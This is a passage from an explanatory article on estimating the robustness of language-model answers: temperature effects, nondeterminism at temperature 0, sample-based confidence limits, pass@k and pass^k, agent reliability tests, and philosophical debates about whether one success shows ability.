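H is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all ten are equally likely. Answers with higher entropy tended to break earlier, but the relationship was loose. The correlation averaged −0.48 for the four LLaMA and Qwen models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Since neither quantity could stand in for the other, the researchers put both into a Factual Robustness Score (FRS):

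$$f = (1-H)^d\,(t_b+1) - \frac{H}{t_b+1}, \qquad \text{FRS} = \frac{f+1}{f+2}$$

The number d sets how heavily the score penalises entropy. With d = 1, an answer with H = 0.1 that breaks at temperature 1 has f = 0.9 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.75 and a score of 2.75 / 3.75, or 0.73. An answer with H = 0.5 and the same breaking temperature scores 0.64. The table gives scores averaged over all three collections. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learned in training.

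| Model | Average FRS, d = 1 | Average FRS, d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.761 | 0.587 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.812 | 0.663 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.855 | 0.740 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.935 | 0.878 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.923 | 0.875 |

Within each family the larger model scored higher, but Qwen-2.5-3B beat the much larger LLaMA-3.1-8B. Size alone therefore did not determine the score.

The FRS is not a probability, and its scale has a gap between 0.80 and 1. An answer with no entropy that breaks at temperature 2.0 scores 0.80, and the researchers gave a score of 1 to any answer that never broke in the tested range. Qwen-2.5-14B can therefore average 0.935 only if at least two thirds of its answers never broke. Differences between the best models may mostly reflect how many of their answers never broke.

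Fastowski and colleagues also took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring answers for each model and sorted the questions by type. Between 59 and 73 per cent of the numerical questions were in the high-scoring group, depending on the model, compared with 27 to 46 per cent of questions about people or groups. The researchers suggest that length is the reason, since a year takes fewer tokens than a name. If every token is right with probability 0.9, for example, a one-token answer is right 90 per cent of the time and a four-token answer 66 per cent. Part of the apparent advantage of numerical facts may therefore come from how they are written rather than how well the model has learned them.

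The models in the experiment were small or are now old, and none wrote out any reasoning within its five tokens. Each model was also tested on a different set of 1,000 questions from each collection, so the averages compare models on different facts. Ten replies is also a small sample. A model with a 0.6 probability of answering correctly will do so in fewer than five of ten replies about 17 per cent of the time, and one such set is enough to make the estimated breaking temperature too low.

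### Studies that found little effect

Fastowski and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study in which Renze and Guven found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1.6 had no significant effect on problem solving. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of questions. Fastowski and colleagues started with answers that were all correct at temperature 0, so accuracy could only fall. In an ordinary test, sampling misses some questions that greedy decoding gets right and correctly answers some that it gets wrong, as with the puzzle if the answer is 15. These differences can cancel out, leaving overall accuracy about the same.

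*Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) compared greedy decoding with untruncated sampling at temperature 1, using three models and 240 short arithmetic problems. Accuracy barely changed for two of the models. Mixtral-8x7B went from 30.4 to 30.3 per cent, and Qwen2.5-3B from 11.7 to 12.1 per cent. OLMoE-7B fell from 5.8 to 3.8 per cent. It was the only model without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, and Grover concludes that this training protects a model against randomness. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on one untuned model that solved few of the problems under either method.

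A steady average also doesn't show that individual answers are steady. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, it has a 0.5 probability of answering correctly on each of 60 questions and no chance on the rest. It scores 30 per cent on average in both cases, but at temperature 1 none of its correct answers is robust at a threshold of 0.8. Grover measured consistency by how much the total score varied between runs, and that variation can be small even when many individual answers change.

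*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared temperature 0 with the default temperature for five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3. The models judged whether sentences contained a language error and, in a second task, translated English sentences into another language and back. The two settings counted as equivalent if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 per cent of the scale. Four of the five models met this criterion on each task. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on the language errors, where its accuracy was 3.4 points lower at its default temperature, and Qwen 3.6 Max failed on translation, where its score was lower by 4 per cent of the scale. Temperature 0 was therefore a reasonable setting for comparing these models' total scores, but the test did not measure how often a model repeated the same answer.

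### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Sampling varies answers by design. Hosted models, which run on a company's servers, can also give different answers at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to rounding.

Computers store the numbers in a language model with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 becomes 1,250. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, the result is 0.1.

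The same prompt can give different results because a server processes requests in groups, called batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so the same prompt can go through the same additions in a different order a minute later. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a common explanation, that the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. The same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a chip, gave exactly the same result every time.

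Rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can reverse the two, so that greedy decoding writes "butter" instead of "eggs", and all the later text follows from that word. The reversal changes the chance of "eggs" from 100% to 0% under greedy decoding, but by only a tenth of a percentage point under sampling at temperature 1.

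Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in 8. No complete text was robust, but every response placed Feynman's birth in New York City, since Queens is part of the city.

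The model must have given "Queens" and the other continuation nearly equal probabilities at that point, because rounding could not have overturned a large lead. The 992 out of 1,000 therefore reflects how often the server's workload led rounding to favor "Queens", not a probability of 0.992. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 doesn't estimate the probabilities that the model would sample from.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much this variation affects test results. They ran five models, all now old, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The chosen options were much more stable than the wording. On one logic task, with example questions in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same option in all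 ten runs for 99.6 per cent of the questions but repeated its exact text for only 36.8 per cent. Its answers were far less stable in college mathematics, where it was right in all ten runs on 44 per cent of the questions and at least once on 88 per cent. Longer replies tended to vary more. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared.

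Reasoning models and agents produce long outputs, so a small early difference has more time to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number or version of graphics chips can change greedy outputs, and that reasoning models are affected most. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of the issues per run over ten runs at temperature 0, a spread about as large as with sampling. Rounding may not explain the whole spread, because an agent also reacts to the programs it runs, and their output or timing can vary.

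Engineers can remove the rounding differences by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts were identical. The change also makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for SGLang, a program for running language models.

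SGLang also lets users fix the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so they can exactly reproduce even a sample at temperature 1. This helps with checking someone else's result, but it doesn't show that the answer is robust, because a hundred runs with the same seed just repeat one sample. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this exact repetition from distributional reproducibility, in which individual outputs differ but each kind of output keeps the same frequency. A claim about robustness requires only those stable frequencies.

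### Settings that users cannot change

Several companies now fix the decoding settings on their hosted models, which can mislead anyone who compares temperatures. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, warns that Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. If a researcher tested this model at five temperatures, every run would use the same setting, and the results would seem to show that temperature has no effect.

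Published temperature labels can be misleading. Some of the reasoning models that Burkert and colleagues tested did not accept temperature 0, so the researchers left the temperature unset and listed those results under temperature 0 with an asterisk. Without the asterisk, readers would assume that these sampled answers came from greedy decoding.

### Which decoding method should count

Since the decoding method can decide whether an answer is robust, researchers have to choose one, and they disagree about which to use.

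One view is that robustness should be measured at temperature 1 without truncation, because this setting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Fastowski and colleagues call these probabilities the model's "intrinsic token distribution" and treat them as the best representation of what the model knows. The setting is also practical, because anyone with the complete probabilities at temperature 1 can calculate the effect of any other temperature or truncation rule, but nobody can recover a deleted token's probability from truncated samples.

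The objection to sampling from the full distribution is that it can pick unsuitable tokens from the tail, which top-k and top-p sampling remove. A long answer may fail because of one stray token even when the model strongly favours the right fact, but short answers run little risk of this.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested each model at the settings its developers recommend: temperature 1 for DeepSWE-preview, 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 0.2 for Devstral-2. They also ran every model at temperature 0. Recommended settings come closest to what people actually receive. If a company's chatbot always uses top-p sampling, an answer that appears only without truncation will never reach its customers. But results at recommended settings depend on the developer's choices as well as on the model. A company could make an answer robust by lowering the temperature, without changing the model. Comparisons between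 models are also harder to interpret when one runs at 0.2 and another at 1.

Fastowski and colleagues argue that a robust fact should stay correct over a range of temperatures. This guards against results that depend on one convenient setting. If an answer has a probability of 0.96 at temperature 0.7 and 0.55 at temperature 1, anyone relying on it would want to know both figures. But testers have to choose where the range ends, and high temperatures can shift most of the probability to unlikely tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.97 at temperature 1 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.03 equally. At temperature 2 without truncation, the right token's probability falls to about 0.025. The drop is usually smaller in practice, because real models spread the remaining probability less evenly. Still, an answer that fails at temperature 2 may be far more likely than any single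 alternative, and fail only because there are so many alternatives. Testing many temperatures also takes a lot of computation, as Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge, and it is impossible on services that fix the temperature.

Tests of a claim about a product should use the product's own settings, even if they are unusual. For a claim about the model itself, temperature 1 without truncation is the better standard, at least for short answers, because it neither sharpens the probabilities nor removes any possibilities. Testing a range of temperatures also helps when the setting may change later, provided the range covers settings people might use. On services that fix temperature at 1, the product's settings give the model's own distribution, apart from any truncation the company applies.

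## Estimating the probability from repeated samples

Once the model, prompt and decoding method are fixed, an answer has a definite probability. A researcher can compute it exactly from the model's token probabilities, but this method suits only short, fixed texts. For any other property of the output, a researcher can estimate the probability by drawing many samples and calculating the fraction that have that property. This sampling method also works for short, fixed texts.

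### Computing the probability from token probabilities

A program computes the probability of the reply "Canberra." by giving the model the question followed by that reply and reading off each token's probability given everything before it. It adjusts these probabilities for temperature and truncation, then multiplies them. This involves no random draw, so one pass through the model is enough even for a reply that would turn up once in a million samples.

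The result is the probability of only one exact wording of the answer. When the program adds up the probabilities of several wordings, the total is too low if any wording is left out. If ten listed ways of naming Canberra add up to 0.93, the answer is robust at a threshold of 0.9, but it may or may not be robust at 0.95. Nobody can write a useful list of wordings for an answer that is a paragraph long.

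Token probabilities can be hard to interpret even when a model answers with a single letter. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied language models that judged whether evidence supported a factual claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. To measure how close a model had come to choosing a different verdict, Xu first told it to reply with one letter. The letter wasn't always the first token. When it was, the next most probable tokens were punctuation marks and fragments of further text, and the other three letters each had a probability below one in ten billion.

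The method also requires token probabilities, which some hosted services don't return. The service that Xu first used for OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b didn't return them, so Xu sent the same prompts to a second service. Both used greedy decoding, but they returned the same verdict in only 217 of 279 comparable cases, or 78 per cent. A probability computed on one service may therefore not describe the answers that people get from another.

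### When the model reasons first

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of answer A is an average over all the reasoning texts r that it might write:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 70 per cent of the reasoning texts lead to answer A and 30 per cent to answer B. After each text, the model states the matching answer with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. The overall probability of A is then 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01, or about 0.70. But in a single sample, the stated answer's token will almost always have a probability of 0.99, and in about three samples out of ten that answer will be B.

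The figure of 0.99 correctly gives the probability of the answer after one particular piece of reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the answer's probability at every point in the reasoning by summing over all the ways the reasoning could continue. In the example, the probability of A is 0.70 before the reasoning starts and either 0.99 or 0.01 when it ends. Robustness depends on the starting value. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's confidence before the reasoning, which concerns whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from its confidence afterwards, which concerns whether the answer it reached is right.

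In Xu's second attempt, the model wrote its reasoning and then its verdict in a fixed format. Over 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict token was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The verdicts in these same responses disagreed with the other service's 22 per cent of the time. Xu concludes that the model had already reached its verdict in the reasoning, so the verdict token only repeated it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly reports that models grading other models' work often put more of the probability on a single score after writing out their reasoning.

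In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They took 3,900 questions for which the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer, blanked out every mention and recomputed the answer's probability. They scored how well the probability separated right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer raised it to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the drop therefore came from the answer already being in the text.

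With reasoning, agreement among ten samples usually held up better than the token probability. On mathematical questions with pictures, the score for agreement rose from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.684 with it, while the score for the token probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219. But on photographs of cats and dogs, the score for agreement fell too, from 0.525 to 0.264.

Token probabilities can still help if a researcher samples many reasoning texts and averages the probability of A over them. The less decisive the reasoning is, the more this reduces the number of samples needed. If half the texts lead to a probability of 0.90 and half to 0.30, averaging needs only about three eighths as many samples as counting answers for the same precision. In the example with 0.99 and 0.01, it needs about 5 per cent fewer. For models whose reasoning nearly settles the answer, counting is almost as good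 and doesn't require access to the probabilities.

### How much a given number of samples can show

Let p be the probability that a sample has the property of interest. If c of n independent samples have it, the natural estimate of p is c/n, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When p is near 0.5, about 100 samples give an estimate that is usually within 10 percentage points of p. Getting within 1 point takes nearly 10,000 samples.

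A claim of robustness needs only a lower limit on p. If all n samples succeed, the limit is easy to calculate, because the chance of that result is pⁿ. With p = 0.69 and n = 8, it is about 5 per cent. A lower p would make eight straight successes even less likely, so eight out of eight supports the claim that p is above about 0.69, with one-sided 95 per cent confidence. In general, the limit is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

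| Samples, all successful | Lower limit on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

At 95% confidence, a single correct answer shows only that the probability of a correct answer is above 0.05. Showing that it is above 0.95 takes 59 correct answers in 59 samples, and showing that it is above 0.99 takes 299 in 299, even with a grader that makes no mistakes.

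The 95 per cent confidence level means that the method sets the lower limit above p in at most 5 per cent of uses, not that p has a 95 per cent chance of lying above a particular limit. This guarantee fails if researchers select questions because of their results. If a test has 1,000 questions, each with p = 0.6, about 17 of them will produce eight successes in eight samples by luck, and the limit of 0.69 will be too high for all of them. Researchers can correct this by drawing new samples for the questions they selected.

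Failures reduce the lower limit, so more samples are needed to reach a given threshold. Eight successes in ten samples give a lower limit of only 0.49. With one failure allowed, reaching a threshold of 0.95 takes 93 samples instead of 59, and reaching 0.99 takes 473 instead of 299. Researchers also have to fix the number of samples beforehand. If they keep sampling until the result looks good enough, the limit will be too high more than 5 per cent of the time.

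A robust answer can still fail the test. The chance of 59 straight successes is only 55 per cent if p is 0.99, and 9 per cent if p is 0.96. A failed test therefore doesn't show that p is below 0.95. Eight successes in ten give an upper limit of about 0.96, so they don't show whether the answer is robust at 0.95.

When no sample has the property, the upper limit is approximately

$$p_{\text{high}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

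By the rule of three, if a reply doesn't appear in n independent samples, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A dangerous reply that doesn't appear in 300 samples could therefore still have a probability as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 such replies in a million conversations. A few hundred samples are too few to rule out failures that are unacceptable even once. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that occasional bad language from a chatbot may be tolerable, but encouraging suicide even once is not.

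Standard formulas can hide this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that the standard error calculated from the observed rate is exactly zero when all samples succeed or all fail. Three successes in three samples would then appear to have no margin of error, although they are compatible with a success probability of 0.37.

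### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers often report success over several attempts instead of estimating p for each question. They use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k independent samples succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

Pass@k and pass^k can differ greatly. With p = 0.8 and k = 8, pass@8 is about 0.999997 and pass^8 is about 0.17. Even with p = 0.95, pass^8 is only about 0.66. Pass@8 is relevant to a programmer who can test eight candidate programs and keep one that works, while pass^8 is relevant to a company whose system has to handle the same request correctly eight times in a row.

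Because p is unknown, both quantities have to come from the samples. The obvious method is to put c/n in place of p, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. For eight successes in ten, the plug-in estimate of pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 0.17. The usual estimators instead look at every group of k samples that one could pick from the n:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

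The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 45 ways to choose eight samples from ten, and only one of them contains all eight successes. The subset estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 0.022.

Milletarì and Kundu explain why the plug-in estimate tends to be too high. It is equivalent to drawing eight results from the ten with replacement, so one lucky success can count several times, whereas eight real attempts would each have to succeed. Raising a rate to the eighth power also magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. The table shows both estimates for ten samples from a model with p = 0.8, whose true pass^8 is 0.168.

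| Successes in ten | Chance of this result | Plug-in estimate | Subset estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.268 | 0.430 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| 7 or fewer | 0.322 | 0.058 or less | 0 |

Over many repetitions, the subset estimates average exactly 0.168, while the plug-in estimates average 0.287. But perhaps only one subset estimate in the table, 0.200, is close to the true value. With eight successes in ten, the plug-in estimate is correct because the observed rate happens to equal p. The subset estimator is useful in tests with many questions, where its errors cancel out. For one question with ten samples, neither estimate is very reliable, because limits of 0.49 and 0.96 on p correspond to pass^8 values from below 0.01 to about 0.74.

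For pass@k, by contrast, the plug-in estimate is too low on average. With one success in ten samples, it gives a pass@5 of 0.41, while the subset estimate is 0.5 because half of all groups of five contain the successful sample.

According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the subset estimator for pass@k requires at least k samples per question. For larger k, researchers have to extrapolate, and Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the data generally can't determine which extrapolation is right. A question with p = 0.001 shows no success in 20 samples 98 per cent of the time, so it looks much like a question with p = 0. In 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one success is 0.63. Adding questions doesn't solve the problem, because different mixtures of easy and hard questions can produce exactly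 the same pattern of results at 20 samples each and still differ in pass@1,000. Singh and Singh recommend reporting extrapolations separately from direct estimates.

### What an average score hides

Suppose a model averages 60 per cent on a test of 100 questions. It may answer the same 60 questions correctly every time and always get the other 40 wrong, or it may have a 0.6 probability of answering each question correctly.

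| Model | Average score | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions always right, 40 never | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Every question right with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.017 |

Both models have an average score of 0.60, but pass^8 is 0.60 for one and 0.017 for the other. Researchers have to calculate pass^8 for each question and then average the results, because raising the average score to the eighth power would give 0.017 for both models. For a given average score, pass^8 is highest when every question has a probability of either 0 or 1 of being answered correctly, and it then equals the average score.

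In repetition tests of 26 open models, Pinhanez and colleagues found that consistency could change greatly while accuracy barely changed. When they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on general knowledge fell only from 64.5 to 61.6 per cent, but the share of questions that met their nine-in-ten standard of consistency fell from 79 to 50 per cent. Accuracy also varied little from one repetition of the whole test to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points at temperature 1.0.

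At temperature 0.3, most of the small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, answered between half and four fifths of the questions consistently, and the three medium-sized models did so for 96 to 99 per cent. Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models. That may be true for multiple-choice questions, but recent tests on longer tasks have also found inconsistency in some of the strongest models.

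### Repeated trials on long tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test built from 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The model talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and edits a database. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state, with no unwanted changes. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

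| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success and by 30 points on success in every trial. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4 per cent of the tasks in at least one trial, but only about one in nine of them in every trial. Reporting only its best attempts would therefore be very misleading about what a customer could expect.

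Claude Opus 5's successes were also spread unevenly across tasks. If it had a 0.665 probability of success on every task, it would have solved about 0.03 per cent of them in all 20 trials. It did so on about 241 tasks, so it must be highly reliable on a large group of tasks and much weaker on the rest. For any one task, 20 successes in 20 trials support only the conclusion that the probability of success is above 0.86. A task with a probability of 0.95 has a 36 per cent chance of passing all 20 trials, so some of the 241 would probably fail at least once in another 20.

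Milletarì and Kundu used the same test to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on such tasks. On the banking support tasks, its average success rate rose from 47.9 to 62.4 per cent. The observed rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks and fell on 28, though many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Across the whole test, training clearly raised the average success rate but made no statistically clear difference to pass@5 or pass@20. Training seems to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

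The same pattern appears when models operate a computer through its screen. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent in all ten. They also tested three smaller models at temperature 0, with software that removes the rounding differences between batches. Results for one of these, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, still varied between runs. Its average success rate was 29.0 per cent and its pass^3 was 20.5 per cent, whereas the two would have been equal if every run had been identical.

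Some of the remaining variation can come from the computer the agent operates. In a separate experiment, cosmetic changes to the screen lowered pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent. Anyone claiming that an agent is robust therefore has to specify the environment as well as the model, prompt and decoding method.

### Variation between evaluation runs

Companies and researchers often run a test once and publish the score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding tests totaling 60,000 attempts, and the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A new model that leads an old one by 2 points in a single run may therefore be no better.

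By one estimate, reliably detecting a true 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. A 10-point improvement may show up in a single run.

The total score varies less than the results for individual tasks, because good luck on one task tends to offset bad luck on another. Over five attempts at each issue, DeepSWE-preview, using the tools it was trained with, solved 52.9 per cent of the issues at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. The stronger Devstral-2 solved 76.2 per cent at least once and 49.1 per cent every time.

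Bjarnason and colleagues also examined where the runs diverged. With a simpler set of tools, two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically differed by the fifth token at temperature 1, and by the 56th at temperature 0, where the differences come from numerical variation instead of random sampling. Two runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and made its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

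More runs make the score on a particular set of questions more precise, but they can't show how the model would do on other questions. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error. For M questions with n samples each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(v + \frac{q}{n}\right)$$

Here v measures how much the success probability differs between questions, and q is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the randomness within each question. Increasing n shrinks only the second term. In a simulation with 20 questions and 20 samples each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 different questions gave 0.025, which made the score look almost three times as precise as it was.

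### When samples are not independent

All these formulas assume that the samples are independent and that p stays the same. Repeated requests can break both assumptions. A service may store an answer and return it again, in which case 59 identical replies count as one sample. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models partly because they might store answers without users knowing. Asking again within the same conversation also makes the samples dependent, since the model can read its earlier answer and repeat it.

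An agent's actions can also change the environment for later attempts. If the first attempt cancels a booking, the second starts from a different database, and its result depends on what the first one did. Li and colleagues therefore reset every task to its original state and gave each attempt its own copy of the tools and records.

Even a weak connection between samples is costly. If r is the correlation between any two of them, n samples estimate p only as precisely as this number of independent ones:

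$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With r = 0.1, 59 samples are worth fewer than nine.

Correlation can also arise when a service sends requests to different machines. Suppose half of all sessions go to a machine that gives the answer with probability 0.98, and half to one that gives it with probability 0.62. The overall probability is 0.80, so eight samples from separate sessions all succeed 17 per cent of the time. Eight samples from a single session all succeed 44 per cent of the time, because they share a machine. A tester who got the better machine would have a 30 per cent chance of seeing 59 successes in a row and declaring the answer robust at 0.95. Xu found a gap between two services running the same model, which suggests that this problem could arise in practice.

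Testers can reduce the risk by starting a new conversation for every sample, using a different random seed each time and spreading the requests over several days. They should also record the model version and compare success rates between batches. If one day's batch gives 29 successes in 30 and the next day's gives 18 in 30, the combined rate of 78 per cent is a poor estimate for both days, and drawing more samples on either day won't explain the difference.

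## Whether one correct answer shows that the model can answer

Statistically, a single correct answer shows only that the probability of a correct answer is above 0.05. Still, if a model has just named Canberra as the capital of Australia, it is natural to say that it can answer the question. Philosophers disagree about whether even a person's single success shows ability, and the disagreement is largely about luck.

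### The lucky dart

In 1976 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny accepted that the player had hit the bullseye but denied that the player had the ability to do so. Another of his examples is closer to the case of a language model. Kenny could never remember whether "seize" is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and he was right about half the time. He held that he couldn't spell the word, even when he guessed correctly.

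*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) describes the dispute as a conflict between two plausible principles. One is that success entails ability, so anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it. The other is that ability requires control, so a fluke doesn't count as ability. They can't both be true, because people sometimes succeed at things they don't control.

The main argument for the success principle is that denying it sounds contradictory. For example, it would be very odd to say that Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly, might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but that she can't hit it. The principle also follows from two leading theories of ability. On one theory, people are able to do whatever is compatible with their own features and their circumstances, which includes anything they actually do. On the other, which goes back to David Hume,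 people are able to do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried. On the usual logic of "if", someone who tried and succeeded meets that condition.

In Kenny's argument for control, Alice is about to draw a card from a pack without looking. According to Kenny, she is neither able to draw a red card nor able to draw a black one, because she has no control over the colour. But she is certain to draw one or the other. If she is trying for each colour, because either could win her the game, the success principle implies that she was able to draw whichever colour comes up. *Abilities and success* (Boylan, 2019) gives a more extreme case, in which an unreliable thrower aims at a dartboard divided into a million regions. If success entails ability, the thrower can hit some particular spot on this throw, which Boylan considers an incredible boast.

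A language model can be in the same position as Boylan's thrower. Suppose a model has no information about when a small bridge opened, and gives each of fifty years a probability of 0.02. If it names the right one, the success principle implies that it was able to give the year the bridge opened, but the control principle implies that it wasn't.

### A good enough chance

An intermediate view is that ability is a good enough chance of success. In *Agents' Abilities* (2020), Jaster proposes that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to succeed. Mandelkern finds a similar threshold in Malte Willer's *Two puzzles about ability can* (2021), where ability involves a good chance of success if the person tries. On this view, Susie lacks the ability because she would miss in nearly all such situations, even when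 trying her best.

Jaster distinguishes this proportion, the "modal success rate", from a person's track record, which is the proportion of actual attempts that succeeded. Ability depends only on the modal success rate, and the track record is evidence about that rate. For a language model, the probability p of a correct answer corresponds to the modal success rate, and the observed fraction c/n corresponds to the track record. A model with p = 0.02 that answers correctly on its only attempt has c/n = 1, even though it has almost no ability to answer the question.

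Both what counts as sufficient and which situations are relevant depend on the context. Sometimes only the person's own features stay fixed across those situations, and sometimes features of the surroundings do too. Robustness, as defined for language models, is a narrower notion of the same form. The prompt and the decoding method are fixed, so only the random draw varies between situations.

### Mandelkern's argument from chance

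Mandelkern asks people about probabilities to argue that ability requires neither control nor a chance of success above some threshold. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, and she will throw at 3 pm. Mandelkern thinks the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then is obviously 0.1 per cent. If ability required control, that chance would have to be zero, because everyone is sure that Susie has no control over where the dart goes. It would also have to be zero if ability required passing the threshold, because everyone is sure that her chance of success is below it.

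Mandelkern argues that people are not just giving the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye, because there are cases in which the chance that someone can do something differs from the chance that she will. In one, a basketball coach is choosing one of five players to take a free throw. Ginger makes 10 per cent of her free throws and has a 20 per cent chance of being chosen, so the chance that she will make the shot is 2 per cent. But if the coach asks what the chance is that Ginger *can* make it, the natural answer is 10 per cent.

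In all these cases, the chance that someone is able to do something is at least as high as the chance that they try and succeed. The success principle would explain this, because a statement is at least as probable as any statement that entails it. The principle also suggests a different reading of Kenny's cards. There is a 50 per cent chance that Alice can draw a red card and a 50 per cent chance that she can draw a black one, so one of these claims is true, but nobody knows which.

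The argument depends on readers sharing these judgments, which could be mistaken because people make systematic errors about probability. Mandelkern replies that such errors usually disappear once someone explains them, whereas the judgment about Susie persists. Mandelkern is less certain about which theory of ability should replace the one based on control. The judgments fit the theory that being able to do something means succeeding if one tries, but the simplest version of that theory faces well-known counterexamples.

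### This throw and throws in general

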